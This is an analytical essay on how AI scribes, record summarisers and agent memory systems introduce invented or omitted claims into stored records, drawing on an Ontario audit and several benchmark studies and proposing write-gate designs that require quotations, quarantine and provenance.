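She actually said "some ibuprofen for a few days". But once the clinic has deleted the recording and transcript, and the doctor's memory has faded, the note may be the only account of her words.

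A signed note also gives the claim authority, because readers will reasonably assume that a clinician heard, saw or measured whatever is in it. A pharmacist may advise the patient against a medicine that interacts badly with ibuprofen, and a specialist may blame ibuprofen for her stomach pain and not look for other causes.

Software agents that keep information between tasks have a similar problem. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, point out that a stored preference can silently set the inputs of a later tool call, and that a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher. Filtering the current prompt doesn't fix this, because the error is already in the stored data.

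### Transcription errors, inventions and omissions

Reports about faulty medical notes often mix three kinds of error that arise at different steps and need different checks.

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription error | The patient says "Losec" (for stomach acid) and the transcript reads "Lasix" (for fluid retention) | Compare the transcript with the recording |
| Invention | The note reads "no known allergies" although nobody mentioned allergies | Look for each claim of the note in the transcript |
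| Omission | The patient mentions low mood and the note leaves it out | Look for each relevant statement of the transcript in the note |

Once the clinic deletes the recording, a transcription error is very hard to find. Deleting the transcript makes inventions and omissions just as hard to find.

### Twenty approved scribes in Ontario

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) made public the results of tests on AI scribes. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, had run the tests while choosing which products to approve for doctors and other health workers. It gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran their systems and sent back the notes, which medical professionals from two provincial health organisations assessed. The auditors later reviewed the assessors' comments on the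 20 approved vendors.

| Error in the notes | Vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Key mental health details missing in at least one test | 17 |
| Key mental health details missing in both tests | 6 |

Some notes included a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Another invented claim was "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings discussed masses. Like "nil known" in an allergy field, this claim gives the next reader less reason to check.

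Wrong drug names in the notes are harder to classify. Drug names often sound alike, so the speech recognition software may have misheard the correct name, or the language model may have changed it while writing the note. The assessors compared the notes with the recordings, so they could find these errors but couldn't tell which step caused them.

These figures count vendors with at least one error, so they are not error rates. If all 20 systems were equally reliable and errors in the two notes were independent, inventions by 9 of the 20 vendors would mean that about 26% of notes contained one. But two consultations are far too few to represent a doctor's work, and both evidently involved mental health.

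The test conditions may also have made the products look better than they are. Vendors produced the notes offline, so they could have run each recording several times and sent the best result. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but nobody observed them producing the notes. The assessors were scoring bids, so they may not have commented on every error.

Accuracy hardly affected the outcome of the procurement. It was worth 20 of the 530 points (4%), compared with 159 (30%) for a business presence in Ontario. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. No criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still reach the pass mark of 371. Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy more weight, arguing that the bidding process also had mandatory requirements, but it agreed to set minimum scores in future.

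Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors came from testing, not real-world use, and that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*, 2026). Officials also say they have received no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 Ontario physicians who use scribes (Mondaq, *Double Checking Doctor Notes*).

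The tests do not show harm to any patient, as the minister says. But Ontario later approved the vendors whose systems made the errors, and there is no obvious reason why the systems would stop making them in a clinic. The tests also do not show how many errors doctors catch before they file the note, and the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked it. The lack of harm reports is weak evidence that no patient was harmed, because somebody would have to notice the harm and trace it to a false sentence in a note, possibly after the clinic had deleted the transcript.

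### How serious the errors are

The study by Asgari and colleagues gives a better idea of frequency, but its doctors compared the notes with transcripts, so its figures leave out errors in speech recognition. Two doctors reviewed each sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

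| | Unsupported sentences in the notes | Relevant sentences missing from the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 191 | 1,712 |
| Major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major, per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Unsupported sentences were much more likely to be serious than omissions were, but omissions were so common that there were still over three times as many serious omissions as serious unsupported sentences. Serious unsupported sentences appeared most often in the plan, the part of a note that other people carry out.

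The doctors labelled 82 of the 191 sentences as fabrications, 56 as negations, 33 as contextual errors and 20 as errors about causes. If only the fabrications count as inventions, the rate falls from 1.47% of sentences to 0.63%. That is probably too low, because a negation such as "no fever" is also an invention if nobody asked about fever.

The number of unsupported sentences also varied widely across the 18 configurations of prompts and steps that the researchers tried, with 25 notes each. One configuration, in which a model extracted short facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced 54 unsupported sentences, over a quarter of the study's total. A configuration without the extraction step had produced 9. Similarly, Hirsch and colleagues found that research agents' citations improved when the final model worked from original snippets instead of another model's notes.

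Changing the prompt had a smaller effect. Between two versions, major unsupported sentences fell from 4 to 1, which could easily be chance, and major omissions fell from 24 to 10. The improved prompt required the model always to record whether the patient had drug allergies. It also contained a general instruction to leave out anything missing from the transcript. These instructions conflict when nobody has mentioned allergies, and writing "none known" is an obvious way to satisfy the first.

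Asgari and colleagues were developing the system as they tested it, so the study shows how prompt changes can improve one company's product rather than how AI scribes perform in general.

Other studies of medical summaries have reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The rates can differ partly because researchers count different things, such as faulty sentences or faulty notes.

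The severity of errors also varies between studies. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits. It found invented claims and omissions but rated the potential harm of individual errors as low on average.

### A summariser built into the patient record

A scribe works from a conversation, but hospitals also use models to summarise existing records. In a 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated one such tool, Epic IP Insights, in a group of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises the results.

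The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into small claims and checked them. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims in 671 summaries as hallucinated, an average of about seven of the roughly 60 claims in each summary.

Yesil Science treats all of these as fabricated, which goes beyond the evidence. The researchers validated the detector on only five summaries, where it agreed with doctors on 286 of 295 claims (96.95%). Five summaries are too few to show that it was as accurate on the rest. Even if it was, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%, depending on whether its mistakes were false alarms or misses. In Mulakkayala and colleagues' repair study, fewer than half of the flagged claims that could be matched with human annotations were unsupported.

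On average, the tool also drew on only 5.8% of the available notes. This makes omissions likely, although the tool did not necessarily leave out 94% of the relevant information, because hospital notes repeat each other a great deal. When users regenerated a summary, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. If a hospital stores such a summary, what later readers see depends partly on which version somebody saved.

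### Notes written by doctors

Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that human-written medical notes contain, on average, at least one error and four omissions each. The model-generated notes in their study averaged 0.4 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions, which looks slightly better.

The comparison is loose because different reviewers counted different things. The study behind the human estimate did not assess how errors affected patient safety. Asgari and colleagues state that they reduced major errors below the rates reported for human notes. If they used this estimate, they compared the scribe's major errors with human errors of every severity.

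Doctors' notes score higher for correctness than generated ones in most studies that compare them. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, clinicians rated handoff notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. On a scale of 1 to 5, doctors' notes averaged 4.90 for correctness and generated notes 4.52. The averages for patient safety were 4.50 and 4.06, and those for completeness were closer, at 4.16 and 4.00.

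*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a trial at NYU Langone Health that covered 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors found more errors in the AI-generated summaries. A draft that gets little editing may therefore still be inaccurate.

However, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a study by Van Veen and colleagues in which model-written summaries of radiology reports and clinical records were comparable to experts' summaries in 45% of cases and better in 36%. Models may do better at condensing a short report than at reconstructing a whole hospital stay.

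Even if the error rates were equal, a doctor who wrote a note may remember what the patient said about ibuprofen, whereas nobody can check what a scribe's note was based on once the clinic has deleted the transcript.

### How an invented claim becomes evidence

Suppose "takes ibuprofen regularly" is now in the patient's record, and six months later she sees another doctor about stomach pain.

1. The clinic's assistant searches her record for passages about stomach pain and medication. The invented claim is short and relevant, so it ranks near the top.
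2. The model writes "long-term ibuprofen use" in the new note. It is following its instructions, since the retrieved passage contains the claim.
3. The verifier compares the new note with the retrieved passages and labels the claim as supported.
4. A model condenses the record into a referral letter, which calls her a "regular ibuprofen user" and leaves out the date and source of the original entry.
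5. A hospital specialist repeats the phrase in a reply, and the clinic files the reply. Her record now contains several documents that agree with each other.

In step 3, the verifier correctly finds that the retrieved passage supports the claim. The invented claim therefore doesn't increase the verifier's measured miss rate, and a second or third verifier given the same passages would accept it too. A citation doesn't help much either, because it leads to a real, signed note.

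Agreement between documents can also mislead. A doctor who finds the same statement in two notes and a hospital letter may reasonably take it as confirmed, even though all three copies come from one invented sentence. Storing the origin of each claim with every copy could reveal the shared source.

Models tend to accept what they find in such documents. In a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported by HIT Consultant (2026), researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested nine language models with more than a million prompts. The models frequently repeated false medical claims, such as advice to drink cold milk for bleeding, when the claims appeared in realistic hospital notes. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, told HIT Consultant that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

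Grounded systems are partly intended to behave this way. A model told to summarise a record should report what the record contains, and if it dropped every entry it found implausible, it would leave out surprising entries that are true. It could still flag "drink cold milk" as dubious advice, but it can't recognise a false "takes ibuprofen regularly" in the same way, because many patients do take it regularly.

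Invented claims can also accumulate. Let a be the average number that enter a patient's record at each visit, and r the chance that somebody finds and removes any given one before the next visit. After v visits, the expected number in the record is

(a/r) × (1 − (1 − r)ᵛ)

Suppose one invented claim enters the record every ten visits on average (a = 0.1), and each invented claim in the record has a 5% chance of being removed at each visit (r = 0.05). After 20 visits, the record contains 1.3 invented claims on average, and this number eventually levels off at a/r, which is 2. A reader of the record therefore sees far more invented claims than the rate for a single note suggests. Copying makes this worse by lowering r, since a person who corrects one document may not know about the others.

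It is unclear how often a claim goes through the whole loop in a working clinic. The Mount Sinai study covers only the step from a stored claim to a new answer, and its researchers planted the false claims themselves.

### Fabrication in agent memory

Chat assistants with long-term memory go through a similar loop much faster, usually without anyone reviewing the entries. After a conversation, a memory system extracts short statements about the user, such as "likes parrots", and updates older entries when the information has changed. In later conversations, it retrieves the relevant entries and adds them to the model's input.

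Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested these steps separately in *HaluMem*. They used a language model to help create 20 fictional users, whose lives change over 10 to 20 years, and generated long conversations between each user and an assistant. Because they had planned the events, they had a list of what a memory system should store. The list for the shorter version of the test has 14,948 entries. Eight human annotators checked over half of the sessions and rated 95.7% of the material as correct.

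The researchers also planted false details in the assistant's side of the conversation. In one example, the assistant congratulates a user and says that her friends Linda and Mark supported her. She replies that it was Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark's name. More often, the user does not comment on the false detail. A careful system would store only what the user said or confirmed.

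The table gives results for four of the tested systems on the shorter conversations, which averaged about 160,000 tokens per user. GPT-4o did the scoring.

| | Mem0 | Memobase | MemOS | Supermemory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries on the list that the system stored | 43% | 15% | 74% | 42% |
| Accuracy of everything it stored | 61% | 32% | 60% | 61% |
| Planted false details that it stored | 43% | 19% | 55% | 48% |
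| Changes that it failed to record | 74% | 94% | 37% | 82% |
| Later answers that were wrong or invented | 19% | 30% | 15% | 22% |

The third row is the clearest evidence that fabrications enter memory. Three of the four systems stored between 43% and 55% of the false details, even though only the assistant had mentioned them. Once stored, these details look like things the user said.

An accuracy of 61% does not mean that 39% of the entries were invented, because partly correct entries earned half a point and systems also had to avoid irrelevant entries. MemOS, for instance, stored 71,793 entries, almost five times as many as the list contained. Many of these may have been trivial details or duplicates rather than fabrications.

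Memory systems that store less keep out more false details but also lose true ones. Memobase stored the fewest false details and also the fewest correct entries. In a longer version of the test, where irrelevant conversations brought each user's history to about a million tokens, Mem0 stored 12% of the false details but only 3% of the entries on the list. MemOS still captured 82% of the list but also stored 71% of the false details. As with abstention, judging a system requires both figures.

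Chen and colleagues conclude that errors in stored entries carry over into later answers. Their main evidence is that systems with better extraction also gave better answers. This fits the conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the systems differ in many other ways. A more direct test would be to give one system a corrected memory and ask it the same questions again. Several of the researchers work at MemTensor, which develops MemOS, the system with the best results on several measures.

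*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) includes a test of whether a memory system detects when a new statement conflicts with a stored one. According to the paper, existing benchmarks do not evaluate this ability. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on persistent agents and found that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or removing it.

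The systems in the table missed 37% to 94% of the changes they should have recorded, often because they had never stored the earlier fact and so had nothing to update. Chen and colleagues tested ordinary changes, such as a promotion or an illness, not corrections of invented entries. But a correction has to go through the same update step, so the system may still retrieve a false memory in the next conversation after a user has objected to it.

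## Holding unsupported claims out of the record

Once an invented claim is in a record, later notes copy it and later checks find support for it. A write gate is meant to keep the claim out of the record. Many software agents have no such gate. Ding and colleagues note that most memory systems treat writing as a fixed extraction step, so they store whatever the model extracts.

### A gate between the model and the record

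The gate works only if the model cannot go around it. In a clinic's software, the model may therefore add proposals to a waiting area, but only the gate may change the record. Each proposal contains the claim, the field it belongs in and an exact quotation from the source. The gate then takes four steps:

1. It checks the format, and rejects the claim if the field does not exist, the value is of the wrong type or the quotation is missing.
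2. It searches the source for the quotation, and rejects the claim if the quotation is not there.
3. It tests whether the quotation, read in context, implies the whole claim. It rejects contradicted and unsupported claims and quarantines doubtful ones.
4. It compares the claim with the existing record. If nothing conflicts, it accepts the claim. Otherwise it quarantines the claim and marks the existing entry as contested.

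The first two steps need no language model, so they give the same result every time. Like any verifier, step 3 misses some unsupported claims and flags some supported ones. Step 4 often needs a model too.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system with similar rules. Ordinary code enforces them, and no model can waive them. A quotation counts only if it is one unbroken stretch of the cited passage, with at least two words and eight characters. An auditing model must also confirm that it checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. If no finding passes these checks, the system abstains.

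The minimum length stops a model from citing "no", which appears in almost every conversation. But patients often answer in one word. If the doctor asks "Any allergies?" and the patient says "No", the quotation has to include the question, so a clinic's gate must accept quotations that include both speakers' words.

The gate should also decide on each claim separately. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, scores whole reports on computer incidents instead:

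S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)

G, U and X are the total weights of the grounded, ungrounded and contradicted claims. K is the weight of claims that offer a valid alternative view, and ρ sets how much contradictions count. In the reference version, the system releases a report if S is at least 0.80. If all claims have equal weight, a report with eight grounded claims and two ungrounded ones scores exactly 0.80, so it is released. An engineer may still find that report useful, but a pharmacist using a medical record may read only the entry that the model invented.

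### Claim states and permitted moves

Every claim needs a stored state so that other programs can handle it correctly. The gate in *TRACE* (2026) has four outcomes: commit, commit with a qualifier, quarantine and reject. *MoM* (2026) describes moves for entries already in memory, such as contesting or revoking them. The table combines these into a set of moves for a clinic.

| Move | Who may make it | Condition |
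|---|---|---|
| New → proposed | Model | The claim has a field and a quotation |
| Proposed → rejected | Gate | The format is wrong, the quotation is not in the source, or the source does not support the claim |
| Proposed → quarantined | Gate | The verifier's result is doubtful, or the claim conflicts with the record |
| Proposed → accepted | Gate | The claim passes every check |
| Accepted → contested | Gate | A supported new claim conflicts with the entry |
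| Quarantined → accepted or rejected | Authorised person | New evidence or a decision settles the matter |
| Contested → accepted or superseded | Authorised person | The same decision settles the conflict |
| Accepted → withdrawn | Authorised person | The entry turns out to be wrong |

The model can make only the first move, so it cannot promote its own claims. No claim leaves quarantine just because time has passed. (A clinic may also require a clinician's approval before the gate accepts anything.)

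*TRACE* describes a more flexible gate. A quarantined claim can be stored with a note of the evidence that would settle it, and the gate checks the claim again when that evidence arrives. In a clinic, this might suit a claim that depends on a pending laboratory result. The system also logs rejected claims instead of deleting them, so developers can count them and check whether the rejections were correct.

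### Four claims from one consultation

Suppose the patient with the cough tells the doctor, among other things, "I've had this cough for three weeks. It was dry at first, but now I'm bringing up phlegm." Later she mentions that she stopped taking ramipril, a blood pressure drug, in the spring. Her record lists ramipril as a current medicine. Nobody mentions allergies. The model proposes four claims:

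| Claim | Quotation from the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cough for three weeks | "I've had this cough for three weeks" | Accepted |
| Dry cough | "It was dry at first" | Rejected, because the rest of the sentence contradicts it |
| No known allergies | "no allergies" | Rejected, because the quotation is not in the transcript |
| Stopped taking ramipril | "I stopped the ramipril in the spring" | Quarantined, because the record lists it as current |

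The quotation for "Dry cough" is genuine, so a gate that only searched for quotations would accept the claim. This gate catches it because step 3 checks the quotation in context.

Rejecting "No known allergies" and marking the field "not discussed" is safer than quarantining the claim. The claim could well be true, but rereading the transcript will never turn up support for it. If it were quarantined, the doctor would see a plausible answer and might approve it without asking the patient. If the doctor sees "not discussed" and asks, the patient's answer becomes a new claim with its own source.

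### A supported claim that conflicts with the record

The transcript supports the claim about ramipril, so discarding the claim would lose something the patient said. A doctor who finds her blood pressure high might then raise the dose of a drug she doesn't take.

Overwriting the record is also risky. The speech recognition software may have mistranscribed the name of another drug, or the patient may have confused two kinds of tablet. If the gate deletes ramipril from the list, the clinic may stop prescribing a medicine she still needs, and the next reader will find no trace of the earlier entry.

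The right change depends on why the two statements differ. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. If the patient took ramipril until the spring, the new claim describes a later state, and the existing entry needs an end date. If she never took it, the new claim corrects a mistake, and the entry needs a correction. If her prescription is still active but she has stopped taking the tablets, both statements are true in different contexts, and the record needs two separate entries. The transcript alone may not show which case applies.

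Some memory systems, such as *FadeMem* (2026), use a simpler rule in which newer information suppresses older information that contradicts it. This is often right for a change of address, but it gives a new transcription error priority over a prescription that a doctor checked. *MoM* points out that a system that overwrites entries cannot undo a wrong update. If two messages name different meeting rooms and nothing shows which takes precedence, *MoM* keeps both until a later message settles the question. *LatticeMind* (2026) picks one value as current but keeps the other, marked as contested or superseded.

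The gate should leave ramipril on the patient's medication list, mark it as contested and link it to the quarantined claim. The pharmacist can then see that the drug is in question, and somebody can ask the patient about it.

The gate must first detect the conflict, which is easy if both statements concern the same field and name the same drug, but much harder if she says "I've given up on tablets altogether". *STALE* (2026) tested whether models detect that new information has implicitly made an old memory invalid, and whether they act on it. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 55.2% accuracy, and most of the dedicated memory systems scored below 10%. A gate will therefore accept some claims that conflict with the record.

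### Enforcing quarantine when programs read

A quarantined claim is harmless only if other programs treat it as unconfirmed. The surest way to prevent harm is to leave the claim out of their search results. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of memory for software agents, describes a filter that removes inactive, superseded and unreviewed items before ranking the rest. The test doesn't show how much the filter helps, because no harmful retrievals occurred under any condition.

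*TRACE* instead leaves quarantined claims retrievable but marked. This preserves more information, but the next model has to account for the mark and keep it when summarising. A model writing a referral letter could easily drop the word "unconfirmed", just as it could drop a date.

Marking data as unreviewed may do little to restrict its use. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, used a language model to extract about 5.5 million facts about tropical plants and animals. Every row has the review status "pending", but the public interface serves them all, including 428,668 rows on safety-critical topics such as toxicity and physical hazards. Each response includes the review status and a disclaimer. Wang acknowledges the risk and argues that publishing unreviewed data with disclaimers is normal in biodiversity research. However, a program that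 reads only the value will treat an unreviewed "non-toxic" as fact.

Systems also have to check an agent's own conclusions before storing them. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), agents acted on revoked information in 358 of 810 runs. A filter on the memory store reduced this to zero, but not when agents saved their decisions. An agent that had already acted on revoked information stored its conclusion as a new entry that appeared valid, so the filter kept it.

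### Storing a quotation with every claim

Wild, Takahashi and Uraki (2026), in *RAG Deserves an Index*, built a database of claims from broadcast interview transcripts that admits a claim only with an exact quotation from its source. A language model reads each transcript and proposes self-contained claims. A program then searches for each quotation byte for byte and checks that the passage belongs to a real speaker. If the search fails, the program drops the claim without trying to repair it. Each stored row also identifies the model and prompt that produced the claim.

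The gate admitted 69,746 claims from 500 transcripts. In a replay on 20 documents, it rejected 29 of 2,724 proposed claims (1.1%), 28 of them because it could not find the quotation. Typically, the model had presented a paraphrase of the speaker as a quotation.

This design guarantees that every stored quotation appears in its transcript. A reader can check a claim against the speaker's words without searching for them, which is an improvement on a link to a long document.

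The gate never compares the claim with the quotation, so it can admit claims that the quotation doesn't support, even though Wild and colleagues write that "only source-supported claims enter" the database. For example, the claim "takes ibuprofen regularly" would pass if the model attached the quotation "some ibuprofen for a few days". The 1.1% is therefore a rate of misquotation, and the share of unsupported claims among the 69,746 is unknown.

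A quotation can contain the whole claim and still mislead. For example, "I'm allergic to penicillin" is an exact quotation from "My mother thinks I'm allergic to penicillin, but I've had it twice since." *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), which describes a similar quotation check, states that matching text does not establish that the claim follows from it. The source may also be wrong.

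Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how often exact quotations fail to support the claims they accompany. Fourteen models answered 222 questions from four American clinical guidelines and were told to attach an exact quotation to every claim. A program checked the quotations, and a model judged whether they supported the whole claim. The judge agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases. The table gives results for five of the models, as shares of all their claims.

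| | Has an exact quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The quotation cited for this claim gave the dose and the purpose but no starting time. In most failures, the claim similarly included a detail that the quotation lacked. Less often, a model made a recommendation sound stronger than it was or extended it to more patients.

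The last column shows that the guidelines supported most of these details. For claims with such an addition, another model searched the sections that the first model had read and usually found the missing evidence. Opus 5 had mostly quoted too little. A gate that compared each claim only with its quotation would withhold 63% of Opus 5's claims, although the guidelines supported most of them. A gate could therefore request more quotations before rejecting a claim. Zhang and colleagues also changed the prompt to require quotations that support every point, which helped most models to varying degrees but did not solve the problem.

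### Signed sources and repeated copies

A gate can also accept or reject claims based on where they came from. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a gate that admits only signed claims. A digital signature is a code computed from a message with a secret key, and it becomes invalid if the message changes. Maxwell's software can sign what a user states or confirms and what a tool returns. It has no function for signing the model's own prose or untrusted text from tools, so the database rejects both.

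Claims from the web must pass another test, because several sites may reprint the same report. The program groups copies of the same text and counts each group as one source. A single report is not enough to support a high-risk claim, however many sites reprint it.

In Maxwell's tests, the gate accepted all 200 authorised entries and blocked all 100 unauthorised ones, of which half were model prose and half had forged keys. The program also recognised all 45 groups of three copied pages, but it failed when the copies were reworded. Simple arithmetic roughly explains why. One of its measures divides the number of three-word runs that two texts share by the number of distinct runs across both, and a match requires a result of at least 0.25. Replacing a share r of the words at random leaves a share s ≈ (1 − r)³ of the runs intact, which makes the overlap s/(2 − s).

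| Words changed | Three-word runs that survive | Overlap | Groups recognised in Maxwell's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 15% | 61% | 0.44 | 100% |
| about 30% | 34% | 0.21 | 40% |
| about 45% | 17% | 0.09 | 0% |

Language models reword heavily when they summarise. "Takes ibuprofen regularly" and "regular ibuprofen user" share no three-word sequence, so this measure would count the referral letter as a second source.

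Maxwell, the only author, ran the tests locally on prepared data, so they show that the code follows its rules but not how many false claims the rules would keep out of a working system. He also acknowledges that a faulty or malicious tool can return a false result, which then gets a valid signature. Likewise, a pharmacy system could put a valid signature on a wrong dispensing record.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested comparable rules in a running system, though not in Maxwell's software. Six agents shared a memory and worked through fictional scenarios in which some claims were false and some agents repeated what others had stored. The ranges cover four model families.

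| Rule for admitting a claim | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% |
| A language model decides | 33–100% | 32–100% |
| Require two independent sources | 12–31% | 5–13% |
| Require an authoritative source and no contradiction | 12–16% | 13–48% |

Requiring two independent sources excluded true claims at a higher rate than false ones, probably because many true claims had only one source. The rule would work badly in a clinic, where the patient is often the only source for what she has taken or felt.

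The rule about authoritative sources did best. With three of the model families, it admitted true claims about three times as often as false ones, but with Llama 3.1 8B it admitted both at the same rate. The rule depends on accurate labels, because a false claim from a source labelled authoritative meets its conditions. Keeping false claims out of the memory mattered in these tests because a model answering from it repeated a false claim 97% to 99% of the time when nothing there contradicted the claim.

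### The costs of withholding claims

Every gate withholds some true information. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) defines two measures for this trade-off. Admission precision is the share of admitted claims that are correct according to their source, and admission recall is the share of correct claims that the gate admits. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims a day, a gate that admitted only what the verifier passed would have a precision of 98.9% (9,025 of 9,125) and a recall of 95% (9,025 of 9,500). It would still hold back 475 supported claims a day.

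If the gate quarantines every flagged claim, staff must decide on 875 claims a day, which takes more than 14 hours at one minute each. If they can handle 600 a day, the queue grows by 275 a day and reaches 8,250 after 30 days. The gate would quarantine about 3,000 claims a day at the error rates from Mulakkayala and colleagues' repair study. If staff can't clear the queue, the claims left in it are effectively rejected, though the clinic may believe someone will still review them.

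Systems can shorten the review queue by rejecting clear failures automatically and by limiting review to fields where an error could do harm. An unconfirmed remark about a holiday, for example, can stay unreviewed indefinitely.

An empty field can also harm a patient. Suppose she says that penicillin once gave her a rash, and the system quarantines the claim for two weeks because the verifier's result was doubtful. A pharmacist who sees nothing under "Allergies" may not think to ask. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) similarly notes, in discussing filters, that a medical agent must not miss a mention of a drug allergy, though a casual chat assistant can tolerate such an error.

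The threshold should therefore depend on what each error would cost, just as the threshold for guessing depended on the penalty for a wrong answer. If A is the harm from admitting an unsupported claim and W the harm from withholding a supported one, the gate should admit a claim only if the probability p that its source supports it satisfies

p > A / (A + W)

Suppose a false "no known allergies" would do 20 times as much harm as leaving the field empty when the patient has no allergies. The gate should then admit the claim only if p, the probability that it is true, is above 20/21, or about 95%. If missing a real penicillin allergy is four times as harmful as recording a false one, the threshold for recording the allergy is only 1/5. These ratios are invented, and a verifier's score is often a poor estimate of p, but the example shows why using one threshold for the whole record is a mistake.

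Even with a low threshold, the allergy should not enter the record as an established fact. *TRACE*'s option of committing a claim with a qualifier fits this case well, and the field could read "possible penicillin allergy, unconfirmed". A clinic could reasonably show unconfirmed warnings this way while never showing unconfirmed reassurances. It would still have to confirm or rule out each allergy eventually, since a false one can limit a patient's treatment for years.

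### Restricting what the model can write

Some systems restrict what the model can write, which leaves less to check afterwards. A clinic might allow only "never", "former", "current" and "not recorded" for smoking status. Software can enforce such a list through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would lead to a value outside the list.

A model limited to a list of allowed values can still choose the wrong one. If nobody asked about smoking, "never" is a fabrication even though it is on the list. If the list lacks "not recorded", the model has to select a smoking status even when it has no evidence for one.

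Structured output, in which a model fills in a fixed form, can be valid and still contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced valid output more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. When the researchers enforced the form through the provider's software for three models, the accuracy of the values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that enforcement can lower accuracy on large, complicated forms. Without enforcement, a model can skip a difficult field or leave it empty, and so keep the rest correct.

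For Wang's database, the model could extract 39 kinds of fact and had to quote the source text for each fact. Most kinds had a closed list of values or a permitted range. The successful runs covered about 10.8 million possible entries.

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Admitted | 52.99% |
| Left blank by the model | 37.47% |
| Rejected because the quotation was not in the source | 9.46% |
| Rejected because the value or type of fact was not allowed | 0.09% |

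About one entry in a thousand failed the check against the list. One would expect a rate this low even if many entries were wrong, because a model that has the list can easily give a permitted value for an unsupported claim. The large share of blanks is more encouraging, because it shows that the model often abstained when allowed to.

Wang then checked 100 entries by hand and found that the quotation supported the value in all of them. This is good evidence that most entries match their quotations, but Wang's confidence interval includes error rates of up to 3.7%. Across the roughly 5 million entries outside the safety-critical group, that could mean almost 190,000 unsupported values.

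An earlier step may matter more, because another language model wrote the encyclopedia text from which the quotations come. If that model invented a plant's flowering season, the entry can have a permitted value and an exact quotation and still be fabricated. Wang acknowledges this limit and does not claim that individual entries are correct.

Other systems make the model point to a passage, and a program copies the value from it. This prevents misspelt names and transposed digits, but it does not ensure that the value belongs in the field. A program can copy "type 2 diabetes, diagnosed at 52" from the patient's family history into her own medical history. Checking for a nearby label such as "Total:" or "Father:" catches some of these errors, but ordinary conversation has few labels.

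| Restriction | What it prevents | An error it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of values | Values outside the list | "Never smoked" for a patient whom nobody asked |
| Exact quotation | Invented quotations | "Takes ibuprofen regularly" with a quotation about a few days' use |
| Value copied from the source | Altered names and numbers | The father's diabetes in the patient's own history |
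| Signed source | Model prose disguised as a tool's result | A false result from a tool |

### Claims of zero fabrication by construction

A system can credibly promise zero errors by construction only for properties that a program can check completely. A program can check whether a quotation appears in a transcript, but it can't check in the same way whether a claim follows from the quotation, because that requires interpreting both.

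Wild and colleagues write that their gate makes "hallucinated compilation mechanically rejectable". This is true of invented quotations but too strong for invented claims, because the model can attach a genuine quotation to a claim that goes beyond it.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, from the software company FlowX.AI, makes a broader promise about the system surrounding the model, which should let no invention reach the user unnoticed. Răduță and colleagues call this property zero hallucination and accept that the model itself will sometimes invent things. Their system combines retrieval, restricted execution, verification, abstention, logging and monitoring.

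Their test does not support the paper's title. They scored RAGTruth answers with the simplified matching check and simulated withholding the lowest-scoring half. The share of clean answers rose from 65.1% to 76.0%, so nearly a quarter of the remaining answers still contained a hallucination. At the threshold they chose, the check missed 16% of the faulty answers, and 58% of the answers it flagged were clean. The full system might do better, but they did not test it. The paper's case study of an insurance company is hypothetical, and even there the hallucination rate falls to 8% rather than zero.

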